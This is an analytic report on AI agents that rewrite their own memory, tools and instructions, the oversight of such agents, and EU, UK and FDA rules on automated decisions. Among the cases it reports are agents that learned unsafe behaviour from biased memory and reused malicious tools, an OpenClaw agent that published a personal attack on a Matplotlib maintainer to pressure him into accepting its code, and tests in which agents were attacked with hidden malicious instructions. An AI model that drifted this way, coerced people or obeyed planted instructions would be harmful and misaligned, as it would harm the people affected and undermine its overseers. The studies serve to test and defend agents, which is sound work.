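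Warning agents about malicious projects had the largest effect. With the warning, the most careful model refused 69.0% of malicious samples, up from 7.28%. Shao and colleagues don't report how many harmless projects the model would refuse after the warning. They also recommend testing each update for safety before it takes effect and keeping earlier versions for rollback, but they tried neither.

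### Newer models on similar tests

Shanghai AI Laboratory, where several of these researchers work, repeated the memory and tool tests on eleven newer models. Its report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), updated in February, again used 40 hand-built cases, ten in each field.

In customer service, ten of the eleven models behaved unsafely in at least 90% of cases once they had the memory. Nine of those ten had behaved safely every time without it. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for example, went from 0% unsafe behavior to 100%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 0% in all four fields, so an agent can read the same biased records without copying them. Liu and colleagues don't explain why this model differed.

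The sales results are harder to attribute to memory. Ten of the models behaved unsafely in 40% to 80% of sales cases without memory, whereas Shao and colleagues had found no unsafe behaviour in that condition. The newer models may be less safe in sales cases, or the cases or the judging may have changed.

Warnings about memory again helped unevenly. In sales, they brought GPT-5.2 down from 100% to 0%, but in customer service it stayed at 100%. Two other models got worse in sales, going from 80% to 100%, though with ten cases per field that is a difference of only two cases for each model.

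For tools, a warning was sometimes very effective against malicious code from outside. It cut the share of malicious projects that Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted from 86% to 3%. But the rate at which the model reused its own tools unsafely stayed at 40%, apparently because it was less cautious with tools that had worked before than with outside code.

Liu and colleagues counted a tool failure only if the agent reused a saved tool, so an agent without saved tools could not fail. This limits what can be concluded from their report that no model showed any tool problems before the agents began to build up tools.

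The two studies share researchers, methods and probably many of the cases, so the second does not independently confirm the first. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025), by a different group, gives some outside support. In its experiments, initially well-behaved agents drifted towards self-interested strategies as they learned from rewards, and bad strategies spread from one agent to others.

### Ordinary conversations and an agent's instructions

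People already use agents that rewrite their own instructions. OpenClaw is a personal assistant that runs on its owner's computer, with access to files, email and payment services. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 220,000 installations. OpenClaw keeps its instructions in text files, including SOUL.md for its character and values and MEMORY.md for what it has learned. It reads these files at the start of each session and edits them as it works.

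*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) explains that these files guide the model but do not enforce anything. An instruction to ask before deleting files is therefore much weaker than a permission prompt. The agent might ignore the instruction or edit it.

OpenClaw can also add to its own abilities. According to *VeriGrey* (2026), the second most downloaded add-on on its sharing site lets the agent find and install other add-ons when it needs them. Anyone with a GitHub account can publish an add-on. Existing scanners check each add-on separately but don't check the agent that results from combining them.

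In *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether everyday conversations make OpenClaw's files less safe. For example, a user in a hurry might tell the agent to send one email without checking first, and the agent might note that this user doesn't want to confirm emails, turning a reasonable one-time request into a permanent rule.

The researchers had a language model write 70 ordinary conversations of 24 turns each, in English and Chinese. They then made four versions of each with one malicious instruction added. They ran all the conversations through OpenClaw on four models and scored the agent's edits to its own files. An edit scored badly if it made the agent ask for permission less often, use more powerful tools by default or skip safety checks.

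Across models, the ordinary conversations scored 3.9 to 6.7, and the versions with an attack averaged 4.4 to 6.4. On two models, the ordinary conversations scored slightly worse than the average for the attack versions. Each attack version contained the same ordinary conversation, so most of the harmful edits probably had little to do with the attack.

The scores measure what the agent wrote in its files, not what it did afterwards, and nobody knows how often a risky note would lead to a harmful action. The conversations were also artificial, although Xu and colleagues found similar drift when they started from real users' messages.

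### Agents that edited themselves on a social network

Agents can also become safer by editing themselves. Liu and colleagues let OpenClaw agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and comment. Some of the agents rewrote their SOUL files in response to what they read. Agents whose original instructions put security first mostly left theirs unchanged.

The researchers then gave one rewritten file to agents running on four models and attacked each agent with 30 hidden malicious instructions. Of the 120 attacks, 24 succeeded with the rewritten file, compared with 35 with the original files, and no model got worse.

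This is probably because Moltbook's agents often talked about security. Of the 100 most popular posts, 34 discussed safety and 12 discussed attacks. An agent that read a different forum might have learned different lessons. The test also covered only one rewritten file and one kind of danger. An agent that had become suspicious and quarrelsome might do very well at resisting hidden instructions.

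That possibility matters because of what an agent called MJ Rathbun did in early 2026. It offered code to Matplotlib, a widely used charting library, and Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, rejected the code. The agent then published an article attacking him personally. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes this as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code.

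The agent ran on OpenClaw. Its anonymous operator later came forward and said he had neither ordered the article nor read it before it appeared, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The agent's instructions included the line "Don't stand down". The operator said he couldn't tell which model had added or changed some of the lines, and assumed they had drifted after he connected the agent to Moltbook.

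He has an obvious reason to blame drift, and he may have written the lines himself. They also may not have caused the attack on Shambaugh. But he apparently had no record of who changed the instructions or when, so he couldn't have restored an earlier version with any confidence that it was better.

### Asking the owner before each edit

A simple response is to make the agent ask before it edits itself. Wang and colleagues told OpenClaw to wait for its owner's approval before changing its memory or identity files. They then sent it malicious requests to change the files, along with legitimate ones such as saving a contact's details.

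The share of malicious edits that went through fell from 87.0% to 5.0%, on average across four models. But the share of legitimate edits that went through fell almost as far, from 100% to between 0.5% and 13.2% across models. The agent blocked nearly all edits without distinguishing good ones from bad. An automated program sent the requests, apparently with no owner to approve anything, so the experiment doesn't show whether a person would have chosen better.

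This safeguard was also only an instruction, so the agent could still write to the files, and sometimes did. StateGuard, a defence built by Xu and colleagues, uses a separate model to compare the old files with the new ones after each conversation and undo changes that look dangerous. It brought the harm scores close to zero but also undid many harmless changes, which Xu and colleagues consider acceptable for the sake of safety. Owners might disagree if their agent keeps forgetting what they told it, and could switch StateGuard off, as many Claude Code users did with permission prompts.

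None of these experiments measured how well people review an agent's updates, so it is unknown how many harmful updates a human checkpoint would catch. People who had to approve every note an agent wrote would probably tire quickly, and many harmful notes look reasonable. Reviewers might do better if they could see how the agent's behaviour had changed. A reviewer who read SE-Agent's strategies for fixing bugs would probably have approved them, but would have had good reason to object on learning that the number of requests for malicious code the agent refused had fallen from 159 to 87.

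## A clinical classifier that tuned itself until it detected nothing

An agent that rewrites its own instructions can get worse at its task, as well as less safe. *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (Cagan, Fard and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Massachusetts General Hospital with Pythia, a program that tunes a language model's prompts without human help. The model used these prompts to find symptoms in doctors' notes. In two of Pythia's seven rounds, the prompt for the rarest symptom missed every patient who had it, although at least 95% of its answers were correct.

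Hospitals usually search clinical notes with word lists that experts compile by hand. This works poorly for Long COVID brain fog, a mix of memory and concentration problems that doctors describe in many different ways. A program that could learn what to look for on its own would save experts a lot of time.

### How Pythia rewrites its prompt

Cagan and colleagues used 400 notes, one per patient, which clinicians had labelled for shortness of breath, chest pain and brain fog. Pythia tuned its prompts on 200 development notes. The researchers kept the other 200, the validation notes, to check whether the prompts worked on new patients.

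The first prompt contained little more than the symptom's name. Each round then went as follows:

1. An agent labels every development note "yes" or "no" for the symptom.
2. Pythia compares the answers with the clinicians' labels. It calculates sensitivity (the share of real cases it detected) and specificity, the share of patients without the symptom that it correctly cleared. If both reach their targets, it stops.
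3. Otherwise it works on whichever measure is too low, starting with sensitivity if both are. Another agent explains each relevant error, for example by pointing out a sign of brain fog that the first agent overlooked.
4. A further agent turns these explanations into a new prompt. To raise sensitivity it adds signs to look for, and to raise specificity it adds exclusions.

The same model, Llama 3.1 70B, did all of this work, and no person approved the prompts between rounds. If a new prompt had a lower F1 score than the previous one, Pythia automatically went back to the previous prompt and used the failed one as an example of what to avoid.

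The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and counts both missed cases and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × detected cases ÷ (2 × detected cases + false alarms + missed cases).

### What happened over seven rounds

For all three symptoms, the prompt from the last round did worse on the validation notes than the prompt from the first:

| Symptom | Patients with it | F1, round 1 | F1, round 7 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
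| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 | −45% |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 | −17% |
| Brain fog | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 | −64% |

Pythia's sensitivity for brain fog swung between 1.0 and 0.0, hitting zero in rounds 3 and 6. Cagan and colleagues explain that a rewrite meant to reduce false alarms went too far and missed real cases, then the attempt to recover those cases went too far the other way. They call this optimisation instability, meaning that a system performs worse as it keeps trying to improve itself. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (2026) reports the same problem in a different self-improvement loop, where sharp drops could follow strong rounds.

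Cagan and colleagues say the instability was worse for rarer symptoms. The swings in sensitivity fit this, but the F1 scores don't, because shortness of breath was the most common symptom and its F1 score fell far more than chest pain's. Brain fog is also harder to recognise than the other two symptoms, so its rarity may not be the only reason its detection was unstable.

Rarity probably did matter, though. At 3% prevalence, only about six of the 200 development notes described brain fog, so Pythia had at most about six missed cases to learn from for improving sensitivity, compared with up to 194 false alarms for improving specificity. A rewrite based on so few cases can easily fit the wording of one or two notes and fail on others.

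The validation notes also included only six patients with brain fog, so detecting or missing one changed sensitivity by 17 percentage points. The notes stayed the same and the researchers had set the model to answer consistently, so the swings weren't random noise. But a prompt that missed all six patients could still have a true sensitivity of up to about 46% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), so it might have found some cases in a larger group.

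### How 95% accuracy fits with no detections

When sensitivity for brain fog fell to zero, accuracy, the share of all answers that were right, stayed between 95% and 97%. Here is how 95% would look with 1,000 patients:

| | Has brain fog | Doesn't have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 950 | 980 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The software misses all 30 patients and raises 20 false alarms, but its other 950 answers are right, so it is 95% accurate. A program that flagged nobody would be 97% accurate.

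In general, if *p* is the share of patients with the symptom, then

accuracy = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × specificity.

With prevalence *p* at 3%, raising sensitivity from 0% to 100% adds only 3 percentage points to accuracy. For the same reason, approval rates are uninformative when dangerous actions are rare.

The experts' word list for brain fog failed in the opposite way, by flagging all 200 validation notes, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was zero. Its F1 score was 12 ÷ (12 + 194), or 0.058. A prompt that detects nothing has an F1 score of 0, so F1 is low for both failures, while accuracy is low only for the word list.

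In its own summary, *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), the hospital's Clinical Augmented Intelligence group (CLAI) suggests that Pythia was optimizing for better scores and raised them by becoming more conservative. The paper doesn't support this explanation very well. Pythia used sensitivity, specificity and F1 rather than accuracy, and both sensitivity and F1 fall to zero when it detects nothing. A hospital manager who looked only at accuracy could have missed the collapse, but accuracy didn't cause it.

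The collapse was reported on the validation notes, which Pythia did not use for tuning. Its prompts may still have detected brain fog in the development notes, in which case nothing would have triggered its automatic rollback.

### Steering during the run and choosing afterwards

Cagan and colleagues tried two software supervisors. A guiding agent checked the results after every round and, if they hadn't improved, instructed Pythia to try a different approach. A selector agent let all seven rounds finish, then picked the prompt with the highest F1 score on the development notes.

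The table gives F1 scores on the validation notes, except in the first column of results. The "best round" is the one the selector would have picked if it had used the validation results.

| Symptom | Guide (development notes) | Guide | Selector | Best round | Word list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortness of breath | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Chest pain | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
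| Brain fog | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.058 |

According to the paper, the guide reduced the swings on the development notes but made overfitting worse, meaning the prompts relied on peculiarities of those notes. The guide's best brain fog prompt scored 0.47 on the development notes but found none of the six patients in the validation notes. CLAI's summary differs from the paper in stating that the guide made the swings worse.

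The researchers think this happened because every intervention gave the system another chance to adapt to the development notes. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The guide did as well as the selector on shortness of breath and somewhat worse on chest pain, so the evidence against the guide comes mainly from six patients.

The selector avoided a collapse by choosing round 1 for all three symptoms, which discarded everything Pythia did in the next six rounds. The paper doesn't make clear whether the round 1 prompt was the bare symptom name or the first rewrite. If it was the bare name, Pythia's self-improvement contributed nothing to the selector's results, which show how well Llama recognises these symptoms with almost no instructions.

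With the selector, Pythia beat the word list by 331% on brain fog and 7% on chest pain, and did 5% worse on shortness of breath. The word list had flagged every patient for brain fog, which makes the 331% gain less impressive. An F1 score of 0.25 could mean that Pythia found one of the six patients and raised one false alarm, or that it found all six and raised 36. A hospital would use those two tools very differently. The gap between 0.25 and the best round's 0.44 could be the result of detecting one more patient.

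### Why the chosen version looks better than it is

The version with the best score tends to owe part of that score to luck. Suppose four prompts each give the right answer half the time. On a test of 16 items, luck typically moves a prompt's score by about 12.5 percentage points, and if their luck is independent, the best of the four will look about 13 points better than it is. On 256 items, the overstatement is only about 3 points.

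Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, found errors of about this size in practice. They had language models rewrite their own instructions and keep whichever version scored best on a small set of items, then tested the results on 600 items the loop had never used. The final version's score was 13 to 20 points too high when the loop selected on 16 items, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256.

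Hu and Tang's results also help explain why Pythia's selector kept choosing round 1. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the version they were meant to replace. They tried stricter rules for accepting a rewrite, but these did not beat keeping the best score over whole runs.

A small test can also fail to distinguish a good version from a worse one. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 development examples right, but their accuracy differed by more than 8 percentage points on 120 new ones.

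Choosing afterwards can still work well. The optimiser in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) rejected its last two prompts, which performed worse, and kept an earlier one. On 500 new tasks, that prompt scored 0.781, compared with 0.702 for the starting prompt. This gain was smaller than the one on the 24 tasks used to choose the prompt.

### A steered agent that improved

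*Improving the Improver* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt the broad lesson CLAI draws from Pythia, "don't try to steer a chaotic process". The paper's agent predicts how far stomach cancer has spread and how long patients will survive. In every round, separate analyses covered the agent's current errors, the results of earlier changes and the likely side effects of each proposed edit. Another program then accepted or rejected the new version.

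The researchers scored the agent's survival predictions by how often it ranked patients in the right order, where 50% is chance. On patients it had not trained on, the agent improved from 59.1% to 65.4%. Without the analysis of earlier changes, it reached only 60.2%. Pythia's guide, by contrast, only told the system to try something else, so Pythia's failure may be due more to that guide than to steering itself.

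However, the cancer data were much better balanced than the brain fog notes, since 46 of the 108 patients in the survival test had died. The starting score of 59.1% may also have been unusually low, because the paper elsewhere lists a fixed version of the agent, using the same model, at 65.9%. Three rival methods also showed the familiar problem of getting better at predicting spread to the lymph nodes on the development patients but 2 to 3 points worse on new ones.

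### Before a hospital uses the result

The Pythia study supports testing each version on separate cases before using it, and choosing a measure that falls when the software misses patients it should find. It doesn't show whether people would supervise such a system well, because both supervisors were software. Yes-or-no labelling of notes from one hospital system is also a much narrower task than running an agent that handles email or refunds.

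Choosing the best version after the run also works only if nobody relies on the earlier versions in the meantime. Pythia's bad rounds harmed no patients because they were part of an experiment. If Pythia had been updating itself while doctors were using it, it would have missed patients in rounds 3 and 6 before the selector chose a version.

This matters because the developers present Pythia as a tool that runs without people. Mass General Brigham's *Autonomous AI Agents Developed to Detect Early Signs of Cognitive Decline*, a press release from the hospital's parent organisation, offers it to any healthcare system. The release describes an earlier screening system, which tuned itself in the same way, as needing "no human intervention or prompting after deployment". That system was not yet in clinical use, according to Live Science's *Can AI detect cognitive decline better than a doctor?*

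The earlier system's sensitivity was 91% on the notes it had used to tune itself, half of which showed signs of cognitive decline. It fell to 62% on new notes, a third of which showed such signs. CLAI's *Building a Digital Clinical Team* (2026) attributes the drop to the lower prevalence. But sensitivity is measured only on patients who have the condition, so lower prevalence doesn't reduce it by itself. Overfitting may have caused part of the drop.

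Some of the drop may also come from errors in the labels. When experts reread the cases the system had supposedly missed, they agreed with the system in 44% of them. A selector that relies on such labels can reject a good version because clinicians mislabeled cases.

*Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (2026) followed a sensible procedure for a similar loop: it limited the number of rounds in advance, locked the final prompts and tested them once on held-back data. Labelling also takes a lot of work. A hospital that wanted 50 real cases of brain fog in its final test, so that each changed sensitivity by only 2 percentage points, would need clinicians to read and label about 1,700 randomly chosen notes. It would need additional notes to tune the prompts and choose between them.

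## Laws on human reviewers and on products that change after approval

Hospitals and companies mostly decide for themselves how carefully to check an automated system, but some laws now set minimum requirements. Some concern the reviewer, for example by requiring that a person can overrule the software. Others limit how much a company can change a product after its original assessment without a new one.

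### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act has strict rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the rule on human oversight. It applies mainly to the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, and must enable reviewers to:

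- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- override, reverse or ignore the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop the system safely.

The provider can build these safeguards into the product or specify measures for the organisation that uses it (the deployer). The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to choose reviewers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

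These duties cover much of what Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight, especially knowledge and the power to intervene, but they do less to ensure that reviewers have enough time and the right incentives. For example, a deployer could give trained staff an override button but set a quota that leaves them no time to use it. A court might find that these staff lacked the necessary support, but neither rule limits workload.

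The wording on automation bias is also weak, because people can know about the bias and still follow bad advice. A provider might try to comply by adding a warning to the manual, which would probably change little. The word "effectively" could support a stricter reading that requires providers to show that reviewers catch errors, but Article 14 doesn't set a minimum catch rate or a method for measuring it.

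Article 14 is most specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera footage. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it. If each of them catches 40% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, 36% of false matches get past both (0.6 × 0.6). If the second person simply agrees with the first, 60% get past. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can be especially harmful.

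### When the duties start

Article 14 doesn't bind anyone yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on two dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. According to the National Law Review, these include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and the original date was 2 August 2026.
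- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A company could keep selling a hiring tool from 2027 without meeting Article 14, as long as it didn't significantly change the design. That gives it a reason to avoid improvements as well as risky changes. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design doesn't change.

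The amendment also softened a general training duty. Companies no longer have to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough, but they must take measures to support that understanding. The separate requirement for trained reviewers of high-risk systems remains.

### Decisions based solely on automation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older EU law, already applies to many automated decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A standard example is the automatic refusal of an online loan application.

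An organisation can still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

These restrictions don't apply if a human takes a real part in the decision. This gives companies a reason to add a reviewer, and the cheapest reviewer is one who approves everything. EU data protection authorities anticipated this in guidelines revised in 2018, under which a company can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Oversight must be more than a "token gesture", and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

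The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this distinction in April 2023 to drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this two years earlier. The appeal court found that Uber had not shown the staff's involvement to be much more than symbolic. It matters who has to prove that review took place, because drivers can't see whether Uber's staff reviewed their cases, just as Cigna's patients couldn't see how a doctor had handled their claims.

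### The SCHUFA judgment

A company might also try to avoid Article 22 by dividing the work, so that one firm calculates a score and another makes the decision. The EU Court of Justice considered this arrangement in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman refused a loan asked SCHUFA about her data. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it worked, but would not reveal how it weighted the information. It argued that it only supplied scores and its customers made the decisions.

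The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, people would lose protection, because SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing and the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains.

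The judgment makes it harder to count a bank employee who always follows the score as a human reviewer. But the court set no threshold for when a lender draws "strongly" on a score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all consumer loan applications, and that was enough for the ruling. It is still open to argument whether the ruling also covers cases where staff reject, say, 70% of applicants with low scores.

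The share of low-scoring applicants who are refused is imperfect evidence of how much the score influences decisions, because a careful lender might refuse most of them anyway for reasons unrelated to the score. A better test would give loan officers the same applications with different scores attached. If their decisions changed whenever the score did, the score would be largely determining the outcome. Article 22 concerns who or what makes a decision, so even a correct decision can count as fully automated.

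EU legislators may relax Article 22 of the GDPR. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed letting companies rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the proposed GDPR changes were still under negotiation after the AI Act amendments had passed.

### The United Kingdom's new test

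The UK relaxed its limits on fully automated decisions in February 2026, when new rules under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. Organisations may now generally make significant decisions by software alone if they tell people about the decisions and let them give their views, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

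Under the new law, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This puts the regulators' idea into statute but doesn't define "meaningful". Anyone applying the test must consider how much the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, interpreted the same idea in its AI guidance under the old law. Reviewers have to check a recommendation actively, weigh it against other factors and have the authority to go against it. If an organisation's own monitoring shows that reviewers routinely agree with the system, and the reviewers can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated.

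The second condition matters because a high approval rate alone doesn't prove that review is nominal. The organisation could respond with notes on what its reviewers checked or their results on cases with known errors.

In the EU, a company that reviews decisions only nominally may have no legal basis for making them. In the UK, such a company is now often allowed to automate the decisions but will have failed to offer the required safeguards. Some companies may therefore stop pretending to review decisions before they take effect, and rely on human review after a complaint. That would be more honest, but many people never complain, as the small number of appeals at Cigna suggests.

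### Green's objection to oversight rules

All these rules are based on the assumption that a suitable person with enough authority can correct the software. Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms, disputes that assumption in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies from various governments. Some prohibited fully automated decisions, some required that officials be able to override the algorithm, and others required meaningful human involvement.

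Green cites research suggesting that people usually can't do what the policies expect. They follow wrong advice and override good advice, and explanations or training often don't help much. Green also argues that the policies make it easier to adopt flawed systems, because an agency or vendor can answer an objection to an algorithm's accuracy or fairness by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. If the official then fails to catch an error, that official takes the blame, as in Elish's moral crumple zones.

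On this view, a weak oversight rule can be worse than none. Suppose legislators would have rejected a benefits algorithm that wrongly accuses 10% of claimants, but accept it because staff will check each accusation. If the staff catch one error in ten, 9% of claimants are still wrongly accused, whereas without the rule the government would not have used the algorithm.

Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using any algorithm for that kind of decision and provide evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and decide whether to approve it. An agency that proposed having staff approve each fraud finding, for instance, would first have to test how many false findings they catch.

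### How strong is the reply?

The best reply is that people can oversee an algorithm when they have information it lacks. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The workers saw risk scores from an algorithm, some of which were wrong because of a technical fault. They didn't know about the fault but were less likely to follow the wrong scores, even when overriding the recommendation required a supervisor's approval.

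These workers had the details of the call and could look up other records, so they had independent grounds for doubting a score. Michigan's investigators often lacked such grounds because they averaged wages in the same faulty way as the software. The Allegheny study is evidence against the general claim that people can't do this kind of review, but it covers only one agency and one kind of error, so it doesn't show that most reviewers do it well.

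Another objection is that Green asks agencies to justify the algorithm, while nobody requires officials who work without one to pass a test first, even though they may also be inconsistent or biased. A demanding approval process could therefore keep a bad manual system in place for years. This is a reason to compare the algorithm and its reviewers with current practice instead of an ideal, and Green's proposal could include that comparison.

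Oversight rules also give people legal rights they can use when review fails. The Uber drivers won on this point because the law distinguishes real from symbolic human involvement.

These replies weaken Green's first claim more than they weaken his proposal. Allegheny County's records show that a public body can find out whether its reviewers catch errors, so it seems reasonable to ask for that evidence in advance, at least where a small trial is possible. Article 14 comes closest to requiring this, since it calls for effective oversight, but the provider could meet most of the listed duties without testing any reviewers.

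### How the FDA approves changes in advance

None of the rules on reviewers would stop an update from making a product worse. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise many medical devices before companies can sell them, and a company that later makes a significant change normally has to apply again. Reapplying is slow for makers of AI software, who may want to retrain it every few months.

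The FDA lets a company use a predetermined change control plan to get certain future changes authorised along with the original product. According to MedPath's *FDA Finalizes PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the idea dates from a 2019 FDA paper, and a 2022 statute gave it a firmer legal basis. The FDA finalised its guidance for AI in December 2024, and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

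Suppose a company sells software that marks possible cancers on chest scans. The process would work roughly like this:

1. **Planned modifications.** The company lists the specific changes it expects to make, such as retraining the software on images from two new types of scanner.
2. **Modification protocol.** For each change, it sets out how it will manage the data, retrain the software, evaluate its performance and deliver the update, as Mondaq's *FDA's Final Guidance Provides Practical Approach for AI-Enabled Devices Implementing Post-Market Modifications* explains. It might promise to release a version only if it finds at least 90% of cancers on scans that played no part in training.
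3. **Impact assessment.** It weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, including their effect on the device as a whole. Better performance on the new scanners might, for example, come with more false alarms on the old ones.
4. **FDA review.** The FDA examines the plan as part of the application to market the device, according to the Federal Register (2024).
5. **Update.** The company makes a planned change and runs the promised tests. If the new version passes, the company can release it without a new application. If it fails, it should not go out.

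The plan must keep the device within its intended use, so the company would need a new application if it wanted the software to diagnose heart disease as well. It would also generally need one to change the plan itself, for example by lowering the 90% requirement. Other changes that the plan doesn't cover fall under the ordinary rules, which require an application for significant changes but may not for small repairs.

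Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) notes that these plans may be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve over time. Under a plan, the FDA approves the test for updates in advance and relies on the company to run it properly. This creates a checkpoint for updates, but the FDA doesn't examine each new version.

The protocol therefore has to compare each version with the right baseline and use the right measure of performance. If each version may detect up to 1 percentage point fewer cancers than the last, ten updates could reduce detection from 90% to 80% without failing a test. Comparing every version with the one the FDA authorised would prevent this. A minimum sensitivity on new patients, unlike a minimum accuracy, could have blocked Pythia's worst prompts for brain fog.

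### European rules on systems that keep learning

The *EU AI Act* (2024) will use a similar approach for high-risk systems of all kinds. Before a provider sells such a system, it must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. A later change may require a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

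According to the European Commission's *Recital 128*, there is an exception for systems that continue to learn in use. Changes to their algorithm and performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and they were part of the original assessment. The provider must also describe them in its technical documentation.

The two systems compare as follows:

| | FDA change control plan | EU AI Act |
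|---|---|---|
| What the maker prepares | Planned changes, test protocol and impact assessment | Description of the changes determined in advance |
| Who assesses it | The FDA | An outside body for some products, but the provider itself for most uses listed in Annex III |
| What needs a new review | Significant changes outside the plan | Unforeseen changes that affect compliance or alter the purpose |
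| Current position | In use | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |

The difference in the second row is probably the most important. A company that sells hiring software in the EU will usually assess its own product, including the changes it wants to make later. It has an incentive to describe those changes broadly, because a broad description means fewer reassessments. Regulators can challenge the assessment, but usually only after the system is on the market.

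*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, shows that it can be hard to tell whether a change is substantial. In its main example, a retailer uses software that was assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then uses it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings. These changes would probably be substantial. If so, the retailer would become the provider and take on the provider's duties.

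The law is less clear about smaller changes. The retailer might retrain the software on the past year's applications, which could make it less accurate for some groups, or lower the cut-off for the shortlist without touching the code. The vendor might replace the underlying model with a newer one. CERRE suggests that regulators publish examples and criteria, and would count changes to human oversight among the changes that can affect compliance. If regulators agreed, a company that removed a reviewer or weakened their role might have to reassess the system even though the software stayed the same.

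### Feedback loops and connected systems

The AI Act also covers systems that learn from the consequences of their own mistakes. For example, if hiring software wrongly ranks applicants from one town low, the company hires few of them. The next round of training data then contains few successful employees from that town, so the software ranks applicants from there even lower. If a high-risk system keeps learning, Article 15 requires its provider to eliminate the risk of such feedback loops or reduce it as far as possible, and to mitigate any loops that remain.

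This duty would apply to the service agent that learned to give refunds because customers rated them highly, but only if the agent counted as high-risk, and most customer service agents would not. General-purpose chatbots and assistants usually lack the original assessment that defines a purpose, so there is nothing to compare a change with. CERRE points out that an agent could begin doing high-risk work, such as comparing job candidates, even though nobody deployed it for that purpose. The Act's rule for changes of purpose fits such cases badly.

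Approving updates one product at a time can miss problems that arise when one product relies on another's output. CERRE describes a hospital where one program estimates patients' risk before surgery and another uses the estimate to set the sensitivity of its alarms afterwards. The vendor of the first program retrains it on data from newer patients, within its approved plan, and its estimates improve. But the alarm program was tested with the old estimates. Although nobody has changed the alarm program, it may now treat some patients as lower risk than before and warn staff later when their condition worsens.

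EU providers will have to monitor their systems after release, which could catch some of these failures, but only once the update is in use. The European Commission's *Recital 155* presents monitoring as a way to deal with risks from systems that keep learning, and says it should cover interaction with other AI systems where relevant. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the Commission dropped plans for a mandatory monitoring template and must instead publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027.

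### What is known about results

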